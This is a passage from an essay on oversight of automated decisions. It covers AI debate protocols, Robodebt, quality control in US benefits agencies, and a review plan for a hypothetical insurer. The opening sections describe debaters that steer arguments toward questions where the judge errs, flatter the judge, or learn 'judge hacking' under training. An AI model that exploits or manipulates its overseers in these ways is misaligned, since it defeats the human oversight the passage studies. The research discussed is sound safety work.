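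This rule protects the judge against false claims. If Alice's argument for a false claim works only because people answer certain questions wrongly, Bob can choose those questions, supply the right answers and win. But he can also use the rule against true claims. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so that people could be wrong about 100 of them and Bob is allowed to replace 100 answers. If a true claim rests on one question, Bob can replace that answer and win. If it rests on a majority of 500 questions, people could get 100 wrong and Bob could replace another 100, but Alice would still have a majority of 300 in her favour.

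In theory, Alice wins only if some argument for her claim survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. The ten tests would fail this standard if they all relied on one human judgement, because Bob would need to replace only that judgement. Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, and he is less sure what happens with real debaters.

The value of μ depends on which questions it describes. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters who train to win may steer the argument towards that 1%. Most of the questions that reach the judge could then be ones that people get wrong, even though the 1% figure was accurate. A claims handler who decides 99% of ordinary claims correctly could be similarly unreliable if every dispute she saw was about lime plaster.

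Developers can observe what trained debaters ask, so they can measure how often people err on the questions that debates actually produce. But those questions may be strange, and developers would still be assuming that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In practice, Bob also cannot list every question he would reject. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. The developers reset Cliff after every answer so that he can't adapt to the debate, and they test him on questions drawn from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of the debate in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

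Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no correct answers to compare people's answers with. Dai also doubted that many claims could survive Bob's vetoes. He gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, where a perfectly reliable source of answers about such programs replaces the human judge. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could replace them all.

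Irving offered two partial replies to the question about ε. One is that a larger, more expert team with more time can sometimes give better answers. If developers know μ, they can compare these with ordinary answers to get some idea of the error rate. For example, if a team re-examines 500 such questions and corrects five answers, that suggests an error rate of at least 1%, but the comparison would miss any errors the team shares with everyone else.

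His other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The method finds the largest allowance for error that still lets the debates produce useful work, but the actual error rate may be higher. His reply did not address the example about computer programs.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objected that a single fraction oversimplifies human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a hard task, and a manipulator can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. A debater that learns to flatter the judge could therefore raise the error rate during the debate.

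Experiments on simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped a weaker AI judge more than a single AI adviser did, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that extra rounds of debate reduced debaters' ability to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The researchers picked the best of several sampled arguments instead of training the debaters, and selecting arguments for both sides worked about as well as selecting them for one side against a fixed critic. In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, training made proposals more accurate but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. The first two papers used tasks such as coding and mathematics, whose answers the researchers could check,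 so they don't show whether debate works when nobody can measure the judge's errors.

### Practising on questions that somebody can answer

Reviewers can at least practise under similar conditions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge but the reviewers cannot, so that the experts' answers show how well a review method works. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, assisted by AI, looks for them.

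Such tests should examine why reviewers reject something as well as whether they reject it, because a reviewer who rejects faulty work for the wrong reason may accept the next piece with the same fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of scalable oversight have tested only whether judges reach the right verdict, and few have tested whether they find the actual flaw. Their collection contains flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most of them with experts' notes on what is wrong. It includes arguments that reach the correct verdict on a computer program but misidentify the error.

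Another approach is to give people something easier to judge. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, which announces a research organisation co-founded by Irving and Pfau, proposes using mathematical theory to decide which automated research looks promising. Software can check a formal proof line by line, but someone still has to judge whether its assumptions describe real AI systems.

Finished research can also serve as practice material, as long as the results appeared after the AI's training ended. That condition would be a problem for the insurer's storm forecast, because only storms since then could be used, and one or two winters provide little evidence about the 2050s.

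## From a corrected case to a corrected system

A review that finds a systematic error achieves little unless somebody changes the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal and government lawyers identified the error and its cause, but the scheme kept producing false debts for years.

### How Robodebt outlasted 431 rulings

The scheme began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Many recipients did part-time or casual work, and their benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme took the income employers had reported to the tax office, divided it equally among the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared.

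Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$13,000, so the scheme would assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully declared no income. It could then demand some of her benefits back. Averaging fails predictably for people whose earnings are not steady. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that averaging, as the government had used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

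The judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes what the scheme replaced. Compliance officers used to examine the files with the largest discrepancies, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped this step and left recipients to disprove the debt. If they did not reply, or the department rejected their explanation, it demanded the money plus a 10% "recovery fee". (Two departments were involved, but Kyrou treats them as one.)

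In December 2014 the department's lawyers advised that the law required it to use people's actual fortnightly income. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Royal Commission found the proposal put to cabinet misleading because it did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, according to Kyrou, its first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, asked the department to address specific legal questions. The department left two unanswered and did not attend the hearing. Carney ruled the method unlawful, and the department concluded it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. It then kept using averaging and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal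 in later cases.

Each ruling settled one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. An appeal to the second tier usually led to a published decision, so the department could keep the problem quiet by not appealing. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also argued that some tribunal members had accepted the method. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission found that this silence had "shielded" the Department of Social Services from bad publicity. Nobody told the department's most senior official about the adverse rulings, although the law required that official to take tribunal decisions into account.

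The manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). The 431 rulings amount to about 60 a year, or one in 200 of those decisions, so a random sample of 300 would probably have contained one or two. A reason code on each decision would have made it possible to list all 60. But the department's lawyers had already been reviewing the first-tier rulings, so a better list would not have helped unless the information also reached somebody able and willing to stop the scheme.

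The New Daily reports that the scheme affected 381,000 people, or nearly 900 for every adverse ruling, and wrongly recovered more than A$750 million. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019. In its later response to the Commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

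The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends systems for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, publication of those decisions, and independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. A new tribunal must now report systemic problems to ministers and agencies and publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou is confident that such powers would have forced the department to confront the matter in March 2017, although he concedes that it could have offered to settle to avoid a ruling.

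### Mashaw's argument for quality control

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before the state ended their benefits. Later that decade, the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made the more general argument that individual hearings and appeals are a poor way to control the accuracy of mass decisions. Few people appeal, those who do are not a representative sample, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. Mashaw wanted agencies to sample their decisions, measure errors and change the procedures that caused them.

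Suppose the insurer underpays 600 households and overpays 400. If 5% of the underpaid households appeal and all of them win, appeals correct 30 of the 1,000 errors and reveal none of the overpayments.

*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) traces these doubts to Mashaw and the judge Henry Friendly, who wanted judges to investigate cases more actively. It argues that due process should cover how courts manage large numbers of cases as well as what each litigant may do.

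### Two American attempts at quality control

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, it had a team of lawyers review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed drafts. Because selection was random, the two groups should have differed only in the review. The reviewed cases fared no better when veterans appealed to the courts.

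The Board nevertheless continued to claim 94% accuracy, according to Medical Xpress (2019). David Ames, a co-author and former head of the Board's quality office, called the figure "essentially arbitrary". Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure.

This is strong evidence against a programme that corrects a sample of cases and publishes an average, but weaker evidence against Mashaw's proposal, which depends on finding out why errors recur. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the Board was still checking a random sample each month but had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. A quality team that has to reassure Congress also has a reason not to look too hard for faults. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a study of three federal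 agencies, describes deep tensions over what their quality programmes were for.

The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, put more effort into addressing the causes of errors. Its Appeals Council reviews judges' decisions and can remand a case, or send it back. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that the most frequent reasons for remand hardly changed over the years, because remands alone did not change how judges and their staff worked. Council members knew from experience which problems recurred, but they had no data to help them press for policy changes.

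From 2008 the Council's reviewers recorded their findings on a form with more than 500 questions, answering those that applied to the case. From 2010 staff also examined a random sample of roughly 3,500 to 7,100 cases a year. When an anomaly appeared in the data, lawyers read at least 60 of the cases involved, studied some of them in depth and took their findings to senior managers.

The data helped to distinguish two causes of error that can look the same in a single file. The Council could send training to a judge who kept making a particular error, but when nearly all judges made it, the Council suspected that the policy was unclear.

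Ray and Lubbers describe dramatic gains in productivity and quality, but Ray was central to the work and they had no randomly chosen comparison group. Their evidence that the Council's method works is therefore weaker than Ho and colleagues' evidence that the Board's method did not. The Council's focused reviews also left the decisions they examined unchanged, even wrong ones. An insurer needs to both remove the cause of an error and repay the households already affected.

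### From an override to a repair

The insurer can start by coding the reason for every override. The Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the Court on Remands to SSA* is a useful model. In 2010 the most common reason, at 15.7% of those cited, was that a judge had rejected the opinion of the claimant's own doctor without adequate explanation. "Other" accounted for only 5.2%. A good code identifies the evidence that contradicted the output, such as "hotel bill shows nights, system shows zero", rather than just "estimate wrong".

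The insurer then needs a rule that starts an investigation without anyone having to argue for it. Suppose it uses 20 codes and each normally appears about four times a month. If ten uses of one code in a month trigger an investigation, chance alone will cause about two investigations a year across all the codes. The missing hotel nights, which handlers corrected 140 times a year, would add about 12 uses of their code a month and have about a 96% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month.

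A single reasoned objection that a rule contradicts the policy or the law should trigger an investigation, because the rule will be equally wrong in every other case it covers. A fall in overrides also deserves attention, because it may mean that the system has improved or that handlers have become less careful. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites research in which people who had come to rely on a system became worse at spotting even its obvious errors. Handlers can override only what they recognise as wrong, so the insurer can't rely on override codes alone.

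Each trigger needs a named person who can stop the affected decisions, and a deputy for when that person is away. In a legal commentary on human review, Mondaq points out that someone who can technically reject an output but has several hundred to clear by the end of the day has little practical authority. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The insurer could staff Gaube and colleagues' three layers of oversight as follows.

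| Layer | People | What they need | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Claims handlers | Source records and time to read them | Change or hold one claim, and report a suspected pattern |
| Systemic | An analyst, a senior claims expert and a software engineer | Stored inputs, versions, override codes and complaints | Pause a class of decisions, repair the system and start a look-back |
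| Compliance | A lawyer and an auditor who do not report to the head of claims | The rules and a log of every trigger and response | Require a pause or a repair, and inform the regulator |

The person with authority to stop the system should have to decide by a deadline, and to give written reasons if they let it continue. A pause can cover only the affected claims. While the team investigates the wind-speed threshold, handlers could decide claims from storms of 55 to 64 miles per hour themselves, and the system could process the rest.

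To find the cause, the team should try to switch the fault on and off. If a test claim at 60 miles per hour is refused with the threshold at 65 and accepted with it at 55, the threshold caused that refusal. The team should then remove both the fault and every correction people have made for it. Handlers who have learned to add £400 for old houses will overpay once the model prices those houses correctly, much as the technologists at North Staffordshire applied a correction that the software had already made.

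The look-back should cover everyone who met the conditions for the fault, whether or not they complained. To find those affected by the threshold, an analyst can search the stored claims for refusals with wind speeds between 55 and 64. Low estimates for lime plaster are harder to trace because the database does not record plaster, so the insurer may have to contact every owner of an old house. According to the Royal Commission, in 2020 the Australian government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the people with these debts probably did owe something, but the government no longer made them prove what they had earned years before.

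Finally, somebody has to verify the repair on new cases. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented authorities from an AI-written draft, but the uncorrected version reached the court. The insurer should check which version is running and examine new claims that meet the conditions that used to trigger the fault. A few claims on either side of 55 miles per hour can confirm the new threshold. Confirming the repair for old houses takes perhaps 100 new invoices, whose average error should be within about £180 of zero. The insurer should also rerun all its reference cases, since a repair can break something else.

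### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

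These articles cover both single cases and the whole system, but they leave most of the method open. None sets a sample size or requires a look-back. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If an organisation deletes its logs after six months and finds a fault nine months after it began, it may be unable to trace the first people harmed.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The duties would probably not apply to the hypothetical insurer, because the Act lists only life and health insurance. They might not have applied to Robodebt either. The Act lists systems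 that reclaim public benefits, but its recitals exclude software that only applies rules written by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26.

### A plan for 10,000 claims and 500 hours

Suppose the insurer processes 10,000 claims a month. Handlers approve or change each proposal, and the insurer has another 500 reviewer-hours a month, about three or four people's working time. That is enough for either 2,000 reviews of 15 minutes each or a second, three-minute look at every claim, which may seem more thorough.

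The plan has to reveal three faults. The first is a wrong threshold, which causes 30 of the month's 1,000 refusals, and the handlers' screen shows only "no storm at this address". The second is that estimates are £400 too low for old houses, which make up 1,000 of the 10,000 claims. The third is that the model's prices stay the same while building costs rise, so its estimates fall another £20 behind every month.

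| Use of the time | Hours | Wrong threshold | Low estimates for old houses | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule audit and boundary tests | 50 | Found at the first audit | Missed | Found only if the auditor asks how old the prices are |
| Reference cases, run monthly | 50 | Found if the set includes a wind speed of 60 | Found if the set has enough old houses with invoices | Missed if the invoices are old |
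| 400 refused claims, checked against the policy and weather records | 100 | Found in the first month | Missed | Missed |
| 400 paid claims, compared with builders' invoices | 100 | Missed | Found with the first month's invoices | Found after about nine months |
| Override codes, complaints and pattern searches | 50 | Possible if households object | Possible if owners compare payments | Unlikely at first |
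| Planted faults | 50 | Tests the review | Tests the review | Tests the review |
| Investigations, look-backs and checks on repairs | 100 | Repairs it | Repairs it | Repairs it |

The sample of refusals should contain about 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Even if reviewers recognise only 70% of these, they will find eight or nine, enough to notice that the wind speeds all lie between 55 and 64. The reviewers should work blind. They need only decide whether the policy covers the damage, so 15 minutes should be enough.

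From the paid claims, the insurer randomly selects 100 for old houses and 300 for modern ones. With 100 old houses, the £400 shortfall is more than four standard errors, so one month's sample should reveal it.

The drift is much harder to catch. With the two groups weighted by their share of claims, the average error for one month has a standard error of about £48. The insurer could investigate whenever the average of the last three months is more than three standard errors (about £82) from zero. A drift of £20 a month should cross that threshold with the sixth month's claims. If invoices arrive three months after the estimates, the insurer will find out in the ninth month, when each new estimate is already £180 too low. It could get an earlier warning by comparing the model's prices with a published index of building costs.

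A fixed set of reference cases would pass every month during this drift, because its houses and invoices stay the same. The insurer therefore has to keep adding recent invoices to the set.

Reviewers who took a second three-minute look at every claim would see the same screens as the handlers. They would catch some one-off mistakes but probably none of the three faults. Spending all 500 hours on 2,000 randomly chosen claims would be somewhat better. That sample would contain about six wrong refusals, which reviewers could recognise if they had the weather records. It would also contain about 200 claims for old houses, but without invoices nobody could tell that the estimates were low.

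These hours need several kinds of staff. A lawyer and a software tester can do the rule audit, claims experts can check refusals, and an analyst can handle the invoices and override codes. Someone outside the team should plant one repeated fault a month. In months without an investigation, the team can use the reserve of 100 hours to review a sample from a subgroup that nobody has examined before.

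That reserve is too small for a large look-back. If the low estimates for old houses lasted a year, they affected 12,000 claims. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 3,000 hours, which is the entire review budget for six months. The insurer could instead offer every affected household £400 and review only the claims of those who say they lost more. Some households would receive more than they had lost, but all would be paid sooner, and the reviewers could keep looking for other faults.
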